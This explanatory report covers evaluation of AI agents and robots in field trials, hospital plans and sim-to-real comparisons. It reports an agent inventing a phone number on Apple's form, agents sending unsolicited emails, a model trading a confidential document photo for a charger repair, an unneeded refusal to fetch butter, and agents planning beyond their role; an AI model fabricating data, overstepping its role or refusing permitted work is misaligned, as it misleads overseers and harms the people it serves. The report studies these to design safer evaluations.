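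### The trial that followed

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, tested the same tool more rigorously. They randomised 103 clinicians at 16 Penda clinics and followed 9,691 patients for two weeks. Their main measure was treatment failure, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency care, and harm such as a missed diagnosis or death. A panel of Kenyan doctors, who did not know which group each patient was in, decided which cases counted as treatment failures.

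| | With AI Consult | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Patients in the main analysis | 4,693 | 4,654 |
| Treatment failures | 102 (2.2%) | 94 (2.0%) |

After the researchers adjusted for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the 95% interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. WEMU's *This AI tool promises a 'second sight of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes this as a 23% decrease in treatment failures, although the unadjusted failure rate was slightly higher with the tool. The two results can differ in direction because the groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. One clinic supplied 23% of the patients in the AI group and only 8.6% of the others.

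The panel also reviewed 2,000 records and found better diagnoses, notes and treatment plans among clinicians with the tool. The trial is good evidence that AI Consult improved the recorded care, but it does not establish whether patients recovered more often. A clinician told WEMU about a baby with a cold whose raised heart rate triggered a yellow alert. She listened to the baby's heart and suspected a defect, which a specialist confirmed. A few such cases would matter a great deal to the families but hardly change an average over thousands of patients.

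The researchers had planned the trial to detect an ambitious fall in treatment failures, from 2% to 1%. One of them, Bilal Mateen, told WEMU that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people. Allowing for patients who share a clinician, as the trial did, that is roughly the number needed to detect a fall from 2% to 1.75%.

Limited use of the advice may also have weakened the effect. The panel judged about 92% of a sample of 1,000 red alerts to be safe and appropriate, or mostly so, but clinicians followed the advice fully in only 19.5% of cases. Unlike the earlier study, the trial added no incentives to use the tool. It also began four days after that study ended, so some clinicians in the comparison group may already have learned from AI Consult.

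### A plan for the registration desk

The hospital should let the people affected by the agent's mistakes set its limits. The group might include a clerk, a triage nurse, someone from billing, a patient representative and a senior doctor with the authority to switch the agent off. The vendor could advise the group but shouldn't vote. The group might allow the agent to search the patient index and draft new records, but forbid it to merge or delete any. It would also have to settle the questions about retries, roles and disclosure that Bai and colleagues leave to staff. For instance, it might let the agent retry a failed transfer once before calling a clerk.

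The hospital could spend two weeks observing the clerks, four weeks running the agent silently and four weeks having clerks approve its entries. It would then randomly assign shifts to use the agent or not, and measure the following on both kinds of shift.

| Who is affected | What the hospital measures |
|---|---|
| Patients | Time from arrival to triage; mixed-up records; how many leave before registration; separate results for patients with no papers or little English |
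| Clerks | Minutes spent registering patients and checking or redoing the agent's entries |
| Triage nurses | Minutes spent rewriting records; urgent patients whom nobody brought to their attention |
| Billing staff | Corrections in the following 30 days, and the time they take |

Total staff time per patient is the easiest result to establish. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it varies between shifts with a standard deviation of 1.5 minutes. To have an 80% chance of detecting a one-minute saving, the hospital would need about 36 shifts of each kind (2 × (2.8 × 1.5 ÷ 1)² ≈ 35), or 24 days at three shifts a day. A change in the rate of mix-ups is much harder to detect. If clerks mix up one record in 2,000 and the agent halves that rate, the hospital would need about 190,000 arrivals, or more than two and a half years, for the same chance of detecting the improvement.

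The trial therefore needs a stopping rule that doesn't require statistical proof. A mix-up that affects a patient's treatment should stop the trial immediately. For mix-ups that staff catch in time, the group could compare the count with the number expected from clerks. In 1,000 arrivals, clerks would cause 0.5 on average, and the chance of three or more would be 1.4%. Two could prompt a pause and a review, and three could end the trial. Someone outside the project should apply these rules. In the Kenyan trial, an independent board reviewed safety after the first 1,000 patients and could recommend suspending the study.

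The hospital should be slower to judge the benefits. Penda's first month would have suggested that AI Consult hardly affected treatment errors.

Handoffs need their own score. A handoff is a transfer of a task to a named person or role, who acknowledges it. Suppose the transfer system fails while a patient is bleeding. The agent might write to the triage nurse at desk 2: "Please assess the patient in chair 4 now. Deep cut, soaked bandage, numb hand. I can't open a record, and I'll keep trying." This message has everything Bai and colleagues ask of a good transfer except an acknowledgement. The handoff is complete when the nurse replies within the time limit the group has set, such as two minutes. If nobody replies, the agent has to try someone else, and the hospital counts the first attempt as incomplete.

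An agent could get a perfect score for completeness by handing over every patient. The hospital should also ask recipients whether each handoff was necessary, and have a nurse review a sample of arrivals for patients the agent missed. Suppose 40 patients needed a nurse and the agent made a complete handoff for 34 of them, or 85%. If it made 100 handoffs in total and nurses judged only 36 necessary, it also interrupted them unnecessarily 64 times.

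### An agent in the App Store

A trial like this measures an agent's average performance under limits that staff have chosen. Kapoor and colleagues are more interested in what an agent can do at its best, because a task it can barely manage today may soon be routine. Their open-world evaluations, introduced earlier, give an agent one or a few long tasks, often with live users or services, and rely on close reading of the logs. The last of the five dimensions is human help, since people may get the agent past obstacles unrelated to the ability being tested.

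Their project for running such evaluations regularly is CRUX. In its first experiment, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 had to build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. The researchers cared less about the programming than about the paperwork, which included security certificates, a privacy policy and Apple's compliance forms. They gave the agent its own computer and accounts. They also told it that it was being evaluated, reasoning that publishing an app demonstrates the ability to do so whether or not the agent knows it is being tested.

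The agent built a breathing-exercise app and submitted it in about 45 minutes. Apple approved it ten days later. People had to step in five times, but four of those were due to Apple's rules or a software crash. The avoidable one came when the agent couldn't find login details it had received earlier.

The run cost about $1,000. Building and submitting the app accounted for only $25 of that, and nearly all the rest went to repeatedly checking whether Apple had made a decision. Partway through, the agent began, unprompted, to delegate the checks to other agents and keep shorter notes, which cut the cost from $35 an hour to $3.

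This example shows how a benchmark can understate an agent's ability. An automated test with no human help would have recorded a failure when the agent reached a security prompt that Apple doesn't let software answer. A test with a $100 budget would have ended before Apple replied. The hospital vendor's simulation might have the same problem. If 15 of the agent's 27 failures in simulation occurred because the copied record system logged it out, and a clerk could log it back in within seconds, its success rate with that help would be 96% instead of 91%.

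The logs also contained a failure that the result concealed. The agent invented a phone number for Apple's form, although it had asked for help with the login details. Kapoor and colleagues think they may have encouraged this by telling the agent that they would judge it on how much avoidable help it needed. The hospital could create the same incentive by scoring its agent on how rarely it calls a clerk. Apple's approval also did not mean that the app was good. The app's sound switch does nothing, and its screenshot in the store has visible formatting errors.

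### What field evaluations can't do cheaply or safely

The App Store experiment was a single run. It shows that the agent can publish an app but gives little idea of how often it would, since one success is compatible with a true success rate as low as 5%. Single runs are also poor for comparing agents, because luck can easily outweigh any difference between them. Kapoor and colleagues accept both limits and recommend reporting success rates over repeated attempts where that is affordable, which it often isn't. They cite an experiment in which Claude agents wrote a compiler for about $20,000.

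The model may be the cheapest part of a workplace trial. AI Consult cost four cents per patient, but Agweyu and colleagues also needed research assistants to obtain consent and phone patients on days 3 and 14, and doctors to review thousands of records and alerts.

Requiring consent can change who takes part. The Kenyan trial required written consent and excluded patients who needed emergency stabilisation or lacked the mental capacity to consent. These exclusions were reasonable, but in an emergency department they would remove many of the patients who are hardest to register, so the agent would look better in the trial than in ordinary use. Penda's earlier study relied on the clinics' general consent form, with an ethics committee's approval, and included most eligible patients. The hospital could ask its own committee for a similar arrangement during silent running, when the agent can't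 affect anyone's care. Once the agent starts talking to patients, they should be able to choose a clerk instead without losing their place in the queue.

Evaluating agents inside real work can also cause problems for people outside the study. Kapoor and colleagues ended their practice runs before submission to avoid burdening Apple's reviewers. They also mention that agents in another project, AI Village, tried to send hundreds of unsolicited emails. In the hospital, an agent that takes too long with one patient delays everyone behind them, including people who chose a clerk instead. The group in charge should count those delays as part of the agent's effect. It could also have a second program watch the agent's actions as they happen, as Kapoor and colleagues recommend, and block any message to an address outside the hospital.

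Results can be out of date by the time they are published. The Kenyan trial tested a May 2025 version of GPT-4o and was published in June 2026. Agweyu and colleagues describe their findings as a benchmark for that moment and expect newer models to do better. A three-month trial can't be rerun overnight after an update, as a simulation can. The hospital should insist on a fixed version during the trial. After each later update, it could return to silent running for a week, then have clerks approve entries again if the drafts have changed much.

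The setting matters as much as the date. Penda is a private urban network that already audited its clinicians' work, so the tool may have had less to improve. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* quotes a similar caution about applying the results in richer countries, where standards of care are already high.

People may also work differently because someone is watching. Some of the monitoring at Penda was deliberate, as it ranked clinicians against their colleagues as one way to get them to respond to alerts. The improvement might fade if the rankings stopped. Among the clinicians who left the most alerts unresolved, the improvement had already begun to reverse before the study ended.

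If the hospital observes shifts with and without the agent equally closely, comparing them should still be fairly sound, although both may run better than usual. An observer at the front desk could also make clerks check the agent's entries more carefully. To test for this, the hospital could leave some shifts of each kind unobserved and compare how much billing staff correct the records from observed and unobserved shifts over the following month. If the agent's records need far more correction after unobserved shifts, the clerks' extra care on observed shifts was hiding some of its mistakes.

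## Checking simulations against real trials

"Sim-to-real" comes from robotics, where researchers often train a control program in simulation and then move it to a real machine. To find out whether a simulator is useful for testing, they run the same control programs in the simulator and on a real robot, then compare the results. Most of this work uses a robot arm at a table. Recent control programs turn camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the banana in the box", into arm movements. Trials are fairly easy to repeat because a researcher can take the banana out and start again.

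### Two measures of agreement

Suppose we test four control programs for a robot arm that sorts medical supplies, running them many times on a real arm and in two simulators. The success rates below are invented.

| Program | Real arm | Simulator 1 | Simulator 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 62% | 48% |
| B | 60% | 40% | 62% |
| C | 50% | 48% | 40% |
| D | 20% | 10% | 10% |

The Pearson correlation, r, measures how closely the simulated and real results follow a straight line. If x is a program's simulated result minus the simulated average, and y is its real result minus the real average, then:

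r = Σxy ÷ √(Σx² × Σy²)

For simulator 1, x is 22, 0, 8 and −30, and y is 27.5, 7.5, −2.5 and −32.5. The correlation is therefore 1,560 ÷ √(1,448 × 1,875), or 0.95. For simulator 2, it is 0.83.

Li, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation*, point out two weaknesses of Pearson's r. A simulator can rank every program correctly and still score below 1 if the relationship between simulated and real results isn't linear. When the programs perform about equally well, small chance differences can change r a lot.

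They therefore added the mean maximum rank violation. Each program's violation is the largest difference in real success between it and any program the simulator puts on the wrong side of it, or zero if there are none. The metric is the average of these violations. Simulator 1 reverses only B and C, which are 10 points apart in real trials, so it scores (0 + 10 + 10 + 0) ÷ 4 = 5 points, usually written 0.05. Simulator 2 reverses A and B, which are 20 points apart, and scores 0.10. Spearman's rank correlation would be 0.8 for both, although a buyer who trusted simulator 2 would choose B and lose 20 points of real success, while one who trusted simulator 1 would still choose A.

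These two measures, like the rank correlation discussed at the start, do not detect wrong success rates, and both simulators here understate the average success rate by 12.5 points. *GigaWorld-1* (2026) therefore lists success rates and risks separately from rankings among the things a simulator should preserve.

### Physics simulators

Li and colleagues used both measures on SIMPLER, their set of simulated scenes for two common robot arms. They adjusted the simulated arm's stiffness and damping until it followed recorded movements of the real one, put photographs of the real background behind the scene, and recoloured the objects to match. For six programs run on one of the arms, r averaged 0.924 and the rank violation averaged 0.056.

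In simulation, a program called Octo-Base was more sensitive to the arm's colours than another program, RT-1-X. Octo-Base never succeeded with the original simulated colours but succeeded 29.3% of the time with one of the corrected versions. To test whether this difference held on the real arm, the researchers wrapped it in gift paper, and Octo-Base was again more sensitive.

SIMPLER did much worse in a later comparison that used newer programs. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) ran five of them in three simulators (11,800 runs) and on a real arm (1,115 runs). The researchers varied the scene's appearance and layout, the objects, and the wording of the instruction.

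| Simulator | Average r | Average rank violation |
|---|---|---|
| SIMPLER (without the test of new objects) | 0.402 | 0.128 |
| VLA-Arena | 0.725 | 0.060 |
| REALM | 0.785 | 0.030 |

Reporting these averages to three decimal places overstates their precision. Each real success rate comes from about 45 runs, five for each of nine tasks, so its standard error is around 7 percentage points for a program that succeeds half the time. With only five programs, a single correlation of 0.785 has an approximate 95% confidence interval from −0.3 to nearly 1. Averaging over four kinds of change reduces this uncertainty only a little, because all four use the same five programs.

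The study also found that new objects caused the most failures on the real arm, followed by new layouts. REALM reproduced this order, but in VLA-Arena new layouts caused by far the most failures, so a developer relying on VLA-Arena might have worked on the wrong problem.

Jain, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *PolaRiS*, built each simulated scene from a video of the real one, which took two to five minutes to record. They compared programs in six scenes, running each program 20 times in each real scene. The correlation between simulated and real results averaged 0.9 and was 0.81 in the worst scene. On LIBERO, an older and widely used simulated benchmark, nearly all the same programs scored between 90% and 95%, although some did well on the real arm and others badly.

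Jain and colleagues got these correlations only after briefly training each program on simulated demonstrations, because the untrained versions gave correlations too low to rank the programs accurately. The programs tested in the simulator therefore differed slightly from the ones people would use. *A Practical Recipe* reports a similar benefit in REALM, where a little training raised the average rank correlation from 0.70 to 0.875. With 20 demonstrations per task, however, REALM was worse at showing which changes cause failures than it was with no training.

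A program can have similar success rates in simulation and on a real robot but behave differently. *X2Real* (2026) compared one program's simulated and real results across tasks and found a correlation of 0.96 for general manipulation but 0.74 for all tasks together. The program put a spoon in a bowl in every trial on the real arm and in 80% of simulated trials, but it went about the task differently in the two settings.

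### Real trials as the reference

Validation of a simulator is only as good as the real trials it is checked against, and a laboratory that tests a few tasks at one table may also rank programs badly. *RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025) spread the real trials over seven universities that used the same type of robot arm. A central server assigns an evaluator two programs without revealing which they are. The evaluator then sets up any scene and task they like, runs the programs one after the other from closely matched starting positions, scores each from 0 to 100 for progress, and says which was better.

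To turn these preferences into a ranking, the researchers started from the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each program a strength θ:

P(evaluator prefers A to B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θA − θB))

Equal strengths give 50%, and a difference of 1 gives 73%. The researchers added terms for the difficulty of different types of task, because a task that neither program can do gives little information about either.

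RoboArena collected 612 comparisons, each between two of seven programs. To check the resulting ranking, evaluators also ran the other five programs in every session, for a total of 4,284 runs. The ranking from the comparisons was closer to the ranking from all these runs than was the ranking from a conventional test, which gave each program 44 runs on 17 fixed tasks. This check somewhat favoured RoboArena, because the comparisons and the full set of runs came from the same sessions. About 100 comparisons were enough for a good ranking. Because evaluators chose their own tests, nobody can isolate the effect of one change, such as a different camera angle.

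A hospital could also use the blind comparison during silent running. Two agents would each draft a record from the same conversation between a clerk and a patient, and a triage nurse would choose the draft they would rather work from, without knowing which agent wrote it.

Other researchers use RoboArena's results to check simulators. PolaRiS scores correlated with them at 0.98. *MolmoSpaces* (2026) reports 0.96 for picking up objects, based on 752 real trials. Its result for opening and closing things is less certain and rests on fewer trials. Some new benchmarks include real trials from the start, such as *RoboDojo* (2026), which has 42 simulated tasks and 18 real ones with standard procedures. Without real trials, a simulated score can mislead for reasons unrelated to physics. *What Are We Actually Benchmarking in Robot Manipulation?* (Jiang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) audited five simulated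 benchmarks for problems that included shortcuts, differences too small to be statistically significant, and gradual overfitting to the test.

### Simulators learned from video

A physics simulation has to represent every object in the scene, and cloth, liquids and people are hard to simulate. Some researchers use a video model instead. It receives an image of the scene and the arm's next movements, and generates the images that should follow. The control program responds to those images with more movements, and the cycle repeats. Like the emulated office tools described earlier, the video model can produce plausible results that would never happen in reality.

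*WorldGym* (Quevedo, Liang and Yang, 2025) describes an early simulator that preserved the real-world ranking of control programs and imitated the robot arm's movements well, but simulated the objects the arm touched less well. A later, larger Google DeepMind study, *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025), compared predictions from the Veo video model with more than 1,600 real trials of eight versions of a control program. The predicted ranking was accurate, but the predicted success rates were too low. For one version, the team also predicted how much new backgrounds, distracting toys and unfamiliar objects would reduce performance, and these predictions had a correlation of 0.86 with the real results.

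The team also used Veo to look for dangerous behaviour. In one generated scene, a person's hand was near a red block, and the gripper touched the hand when told "Quick, grab the red block!" In another, the arm closed a laptop that had scissors lying on it. The arm did the same things when the team staged both scenes with real props. As with emulated tools, this kind of search is useful even if the success rates are wrong. Finding no dangerous behaviour in Veo would be less reassuring, since objects sometimes appeared from nowhere and each run lasted only eight seconds.

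Other video models make tasks too easy. *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) found this with both models it compared. *DreamTrue* (2026) attributes the problem partly to models that show failed grasps as successes. Its own model cut the average error in success rates from 12.9 points to 7.1, but this error was measured against a physics simulator and could be larger on a real arm.

Simulations can also rank programs in the wrong order. Jain and colleagues tested an openly available video model and found a rank violation of 0.22. In *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026), some models reversed the real order of two programs when the researchers saved computing time by generating each video in two steps instead of ten.

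*Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports the highest correlation between simulated and real results, 0.983, for six programs each tested in the same 90 sessions. But its video model received the sequence of actions along with the first image, so the programs apparently could not react to mistakes in the video. *PlayWorld* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.877, based on 20 real and 50 simulated runs per program.

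### Correcting a simulated score with a few real runs

A high correlation across programs doesn't give the hospital the success rate of the one agent it wants to buy. For that, it can run the agent many times in simulation and a few times on real arrivals, rebuild those real arrivals in the simulator, and use the pairs to correct the simulated score:

corrected rate = simulated average + average of (real result − simulated result) over the pairs

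Suppose the agent succeeds in 78% of 1,000 simulated arrivals. In 50 pairs of real and simulated trials, its success rate is 16 percentage points lower in the real trials. The corrected rate is 78 − 16 = 62%. If records sometimes become locked in the real department but never in the simulation, the pairs include those failures at roughly their real frequency.

The 50 real runs alone would also give an estimate. Whether the simulated runs make it more precise depends on how much the paired differences vary. The squared standard error of the corrected rate is the variance of the paired differences divided by 50, plus the variance of the simulated results divided by 1,000.

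| What the estimate uses | Standard error | Real runs needed for the same precision without simulation |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 simulated runs and 50 pairs, 8 of which succeed only in simulation | 5.3 points | 82 |
| 1,000 simulated runs and 50 pairs, 10 of which succeed only in simulation and 2 only in reality | 6.7 points | 53 |
| 50 real runs alone | 6.9 points | 50 |

The average difference is −16 points in both of the first two rows. In the first row, every disagreement goes the same way, so the simulator's error is consistent and easy to subtract. In the second, 20% of pairs disagree in one direction and 4% in the other, and simulation saves the hospital only about three real runs. A million extra simulated runs would reduce the uncertainty only from 5.3 to 5.2, because nearly all of what remains comes from the 50 pairs.

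In *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) tested this kind of correction on a robot arm with about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items. They used 60 pairs of real and simulated trials at a time and added hundreds of simulated runs. They tested how one control program, trained only to put a tomato on a plate, handled other objects. The correlation between paired results was 0.72, and the correction reduced the number of real trials needed by more than 25%. For a second program, the correlation was 0.59 and the reduction was just over 20%.

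Then they dropped the hardest of the second program's four starting positions. The correlation fell to −0.05 and the saving disappeared, although the program and the simulator hadn't changed. The simulator apparently predicted that the hardest position would be difficult, but not which objects would cause trouble in the other three. A hospital could have the same problem if its simulator distinguishes patients with no papers from everyone else but is otherwise no better than guessing.

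The correction also doesn't help with rare harm. If mix-ups are too rare to appear in either the 50 real arrivals or the simulation, the corrected rate will be zero.

### Conditions for a valid correction

The hospital has to draw the 50 real arrivals at random from the work it intends to give the agent. If it tests the agent only on quiet mornings, it learns the correction only for quiet mornings. The 1,000 simulated arrivals need the same mix of patients as the real ones. Staff should build them the same way as the 50 paired simulations, for instance from the patient's complaint, papers and language. If they instead base the paired simulations on transcripts of the real runs, those will match reality better than the 1,000, and the correction will be too small.

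The agent, including its prompt and tools, must stay the same throughout. If the vendor updates it after the real runs, the −16 points apply to an agent the hospital no longer has. Brief training on simulated examples, as in PolaRiS, creates a similar problem. The hospital could still use the trained version in simulation if it used it for both the 1,000 runs and the pairs, but the real runs must use the version it will deploy.

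The vendor must not use the test pairs to improve the simulator. Suppose it adjusts the simulator until the eight arrivals that succeeded only in simulation fail there too. The average difference in the 50 pairs falls to zero. If the other simulated arrivals still succeed 77% of the time, the corrected rate rises to 77%, even though the agent is no better. The vendor can use one set of pairs to improve the simulator, but the hospital then needs a fresh set for the correction. A new agent also needs new pairs because, as *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) warns, a simulator tuned on familiar programs may misrank a program that reaches new situations or exploits a flaw in the simulation.

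### From robot arms to offices

The formula can measure rank violations among office agents as well as robot control programs. The closest equivalent for office agents so far is the 451-person comparison of real and simulated customers, but it included only one agent, so there was no ranking to check.

Repeating a trial is harder in an office. RoboArena's evaluators could run seven programs from nearly the same starting position, but once one agent has registered a patient, that patient already knows the questions a second agent would ask. The hospital would have to assign each arriving patient to one agent at random and compare the agents' success rates. If those rates average about 62%, it would need about 370 patients per agent to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference.

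The runs also affect one another. An agent that takes too long with one patient leaves the next one more impatient, so 50 arrivals from a single afternoon contain less information than 50 spread over a month. Staff may give the agent extra help if they know which arrivals will be evaluated. The hospital can avoid this by choosing the 50 at random from the logs after the shifts end.

People and organisations change their behaviour in response to an agent, unlike the objects a robot arm handles. Clerks may stop reading the entries they approve, patients may learn which answers get them through faster, and a manager may move a clerk to another desk because the agent seems to be handling the work. Penda's clinicians got more out of the same model once colleagues had coached them. The −16 points could therefore shrink or grow within months, even if neither the agent nor the simulator changes.

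The hospital can check for a shift by collecting new pairs every few months, but with 50 pairs per batch it would reliably detect only a shift of about 20 points or more. For an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point shift, it would need about 210 pairs per batch, even if every disagreement went the same way.

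## What embodied adaptation would require

Suppose the registration agent has wheels, a camera, a screen and a tray, and meets patients in the waiting room. The network fails, the patient in chair 4 is bleeding through a bandage, and an empty bed blocks the corridor to triage. An agent on a desk computer would normally message a nurse for help, but without a network the robot has to go and find one.

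The robot last received the position of the nurse's badge 40 seconds ago. At a walking speed of 1.2 metres per second, the nurse could be 48 metres from there. Going round the bed takes two minutes, and nobody is watching the patient in the meantime. The nurse may be halfway through an injection when the robot arrives, so it has to decide whether to interrupt. It also needs somewhere to wait where it won't obstruct the porters who come to move the bed.

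In embodied adaptation, an embodied agent revises its task, role or method as physical and social conditions change. Bai and colleagues point out that a robot has to do this using sensory information that may be incomplete, late or contradictory, while its own actions keep changing the situation. Their 120 healthcare trajectories, described earlier, contained only text.

The twelve tasks in those trajectories came from an earlier study, *Towards Considerate Embodied AI* (Bai, Han and colleagues, 2026), in which healthcare staff and other stakeholders helped design robots, from rough concepts to detailed prototypes. In the emergency department, for example, a robot might register patients, guide them or deliver supplies. In long-term rehabilitation it might check residents' identities or track their therapy, and in a sleep clinic it might monitor people overnight. According to Bai and colleagues,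 participants wanted robots to be attuned to context, responsive to social dynamics, mindful of expectations and grounded in deployment. Robot tests usually measure speed or completion rates instead. A hospital can use co-design to learn what its staff want from a robot, but someone still has to test whether a robot can do it.

### From an instruction to a movement

Many advanced robots divide the work between two models. A language model decides what to do next, such as fetching a nurse, and a vision-language-action model produces the movements. Most of the control programs in the previous section, which were compared in simulation and on real robot arms, are vision-language-action models.

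*π*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot-control model built by the robotics company Physical Intelligence. The model receives images from three cameras, the positions of the robot's joints and grippers, and an instruction such as "make me an espresso". It first generates a text instruction for a smaller task, such as picking up the coffee cup. A separate part of the model then turns the images and text into a short sequence of joint angles and gripper commands, at 50 per second.

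The model starts from Gemma 3, a general model of images and text, so it has some knowledge of what a cup looks like before it controls an arm. It learns movement from tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations on many different robots. Physical Intelligence explains that its 2026 successor to the model can also take in recent observations, pictures of the intended next state, and labels for how fast and how well to do the job.

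These models are still unreliable outside the tasks they were trained on. *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), an evidence review for Epoch AI, found that robots were already delivering food and moving goods around warehouses commercially, while most work that involves handling objects remained in the lab. Few demonstrations showed a robot coping with new objects or places, though robots had folded laundry and tidied in homes that were new to them. On this evidence, the hospital's robot could plausibly drive to triage, but we can't assume that it could replace a bandage.

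### Which parts of the problem existing tests cover

Three recent benchmarks each cover part of the robot's situation. *Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025) tests how well language models can control a small wheeled robot to deliver butter in an office. It was developed by Andon Labs, which also runs the AI shops described earlier. The robot has no arms, so the test measures the language model's decisions without the difficulties of gripping. Each model completed 30 runs, five for each of six tasks. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, succeeded in 40% of runs. Three people who operated the robot through the same tools averaged 95%, although they didn't know the tasks or the layout beforehand.

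*FieldWorkArena* (Takahashi, Moteki et al., 2025) tested whether models could understand workplaces from photographs, videos and manuals. Its 886 tasks include spotting workers without protective equipment and estimating the distance between objects. *The Agent's First Day* (Fu, Mei et al., 2026) introduced TraineeBench, in which an agent plays an office trainee with deadlines, interruptions and information it has to find for itself. The best of ten models completed 45% of the tasks.

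| Benchmark | Body | Site | Consequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Butter-Bench | Real wheeled robot | Real office, staged tasks | Real but minor, such as a damaged robot |
| FieldWorkArena | None | Real factories, warehouses and shops on film, with actors in the shops | None |
| TraineeBench | None | Simulated office with simulated colleagues | None |

Even with a good score on all three, the hospital would still have no test in which a robot's mistake could hurt somebody. Butter-Bench tested models from 2025, so newer ones may do better.

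### Working out what is happening

Suppose a robot's map shows a corridor as open, but its camera seems to show a bed blocking it. To decide which is right, the robot has to combine how often the corridor is blocked with how often the camera is wrong. If the corridor is blocked 5% of the time, and the camera reports a blockage in 90% of cases where there is one and 10% of cases where there isn't, the probability of a real blockage after one report is only 32% (0.045 ÷ (0.045 + 0.095)). A second report from a different angle raises it to 81% if its errors are independent. A three-second look from another angle is therefore worth taking before a two-minute detour. Another photo from the same spot is worth less, because anything that caused an error in the first photo will probably still be there.

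Models aren't yet good at the first step, perceiving the scene. In FieldWorkArena, where answers can earn partial credit, GPT-5.2 scored 0.81 at extracting procedures from documents but 0.42 at finding things like safety violations in images. It averaged 0.52 across all such perception tasks, while people scored 0.74 on a random sample of them. Takahashi and colleagues estimated some of the distances in the answer key by eye, which may be one reason people scored well below 1.

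Butter-Bench tests whether a model notices that its information is out of date. The robot goes to a person's marked position and must notice that the person has moved, then ask where they are. Every model failed every time, and every human operator succeeded. Models also planned routes badly. When limited to four metres per move, they tended to choose points on a straight line to the target, ignoring the walls. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in 60% of these runs, but Sharrock and colleagues attributed that to luck, because repeated failed attempts happened to carry the robot round a corner.

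The hospital could test this requirement in a drill, by moving the nurse after the robot receives her position or parking a bed where the map shows a clear route. The score should include how long the robot acted on the false information, as well as whether it reached her.

### Acting in time

A large model needs time to compute each set of movements, and the world changes while it does. If a sequence of 50 commands covers one second, a robot travelling at one metre per second could move a metre before the model responds to a child stepping out. The robot therefore needs a simpler system that stops the wheels as soon as a sensor detects an obstacle, without waiting for the model. In 2025, Physical Intelligence introduced a method that it says keeps the movements large models produce fast and precise despite these delays.

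Rivière and Denain report that robots are typically 3 to 10 times slower than people, but don't regard speed as the main obstacle to using them. A robot that folds laundry slowly can make up for it by working all night. But a bleeding patient can't wait, so the robot may have to recognise that it is too slow and shout for the nearest clerk.

An agent also has to set aside other work when something interrupts it. TraineeBench tests this by giving agents meetings to attend in the middle of longer tasks. Gemini 3 Flash completed 50% of tasks in scenarios with two tasks and 36% in scenarios with six, though GPT-5.1 did about equally badly in both (20% and 21%).

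In a drill with a mannequin, timing should start when the bandage soaks through and stop when someone who can help knows about it. The hospital should count how many runs meet its time limit instead of averaging the times. Nine runs of one minute and one of eleven average two minutes, even though the patient waited far too long in the last one.

### Acts that can't be undone

Unlike a registration agent that enters the wrong date of birth, a robot that injures a patient by catching a drip line with its wheel can't undo its mistake. Before it moves, the robot needs to identify which errors it couldn't reverse and keep a larger safety margin where they could happen.

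The safety margin a robot needs depends on how accurately it estimates its own position. If its stopping error follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10 centimetres, a robot that aims to stop 10 centimetres from a stair will go over the edge about 16% of the time. If it aims to stop 30 centimetres away, that falls to about 0.1%. The hospital can calculate this margin in advance, provided the robot recognises the stair.

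We can't assume that a model will account for the physical limits of the robot it controls. In Butter-Bench, a model drove its wheeled robot towards stairs until the researchers told it that it had wheels. It then avoided stairs, but models often failed to distinguish them from ramps. In one case, a model moved closer to photograph the stairs so that it could warn people about them, and drove off the edge. Sharrock and colleagues say that listing every physical limit in the prompt would not be feasible for a more complex robot.

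Some designers reduce the danger by keeping people away. Rivière and Denain describe Amazon's Vulcan, a warehouse arm that handles both books and fragile snacks. It works in an area without people and calls for human help when it can't handle an item. A hospital robot can also call for help, but a hospital can't keep people out of areas such as the waiting room.

A tester can replace the stairs with a taped line and the drip line with a loose cord, then count how often the robot crosses either. The trials should include dim light, a wet floor and a slightly displaced camera, because the robot's safety margins need to hold in imperfect conditions too.

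### Changing the plan without changing the role

When the corridor is blocked, the robot should be free to take another route, postpone registration or ask a visitor to fetch somebody, but not to examine the wound. The staff group that sets the agent's limits could give it one list of methods it may change and another of acts that need permission. Ordinary software should enforce the second list, for example by limiting the force of the robot's arm or keeping it out of treatment rooms, because a model under pressure may find reasons to ignore an instruction.

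In the text study by Bai and colleagues, action plans that stated a limit on the agent's ability or authority rose from 8 of 120 at the light stage to 44 at the heavy stage. Plans that went beyond the agent's nominal role also became more common, so stating limits more often evidently didn't stop agents from overstepping them. Plans for the agent itself to monitor the person's condition rose from 6 to 49, and GPT-5.5 proposed this about three times as often as Claude Opus 4.8 at the heavy stage. A robot that did this would have to stay near the patient and point a camera at them, so the hospital would need to decide whether it wants that.

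A model controlling a robot can also interpret its role too narrowly. Llama 4 Maverick refused to fetch the butter because it had no arms, even though its instructions described the robot's body. In a separate trial, Sharrock and colleagues let the battery run low, made the model believe the charger was broken, and offered to fix the charger in exchange for a picture of a confidential document on an unoccupied desk. Claude Opus 4.1 sent the picture, though it may not have understood that the document was confidential.

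The hospital could test this requirement by repeating an emergency with different permissions. If staff allow the robot to tell patients to press on a bandage in the first run and forbid it in the second, the robot should give that advice only in the first run but look for a nurse in both.

### Handing over a physical situation

A written handoff describes what the patient needs. A robot's handoff also has to include where the patient is, what the robot is carrying, what it has left unfinished and whether it is about to move. A nurse could drop a tray if the robot starts to reverse while she is taking it. The robot should stay still until the nurse confirms that she has what she needs, unless staying still is dangerous.

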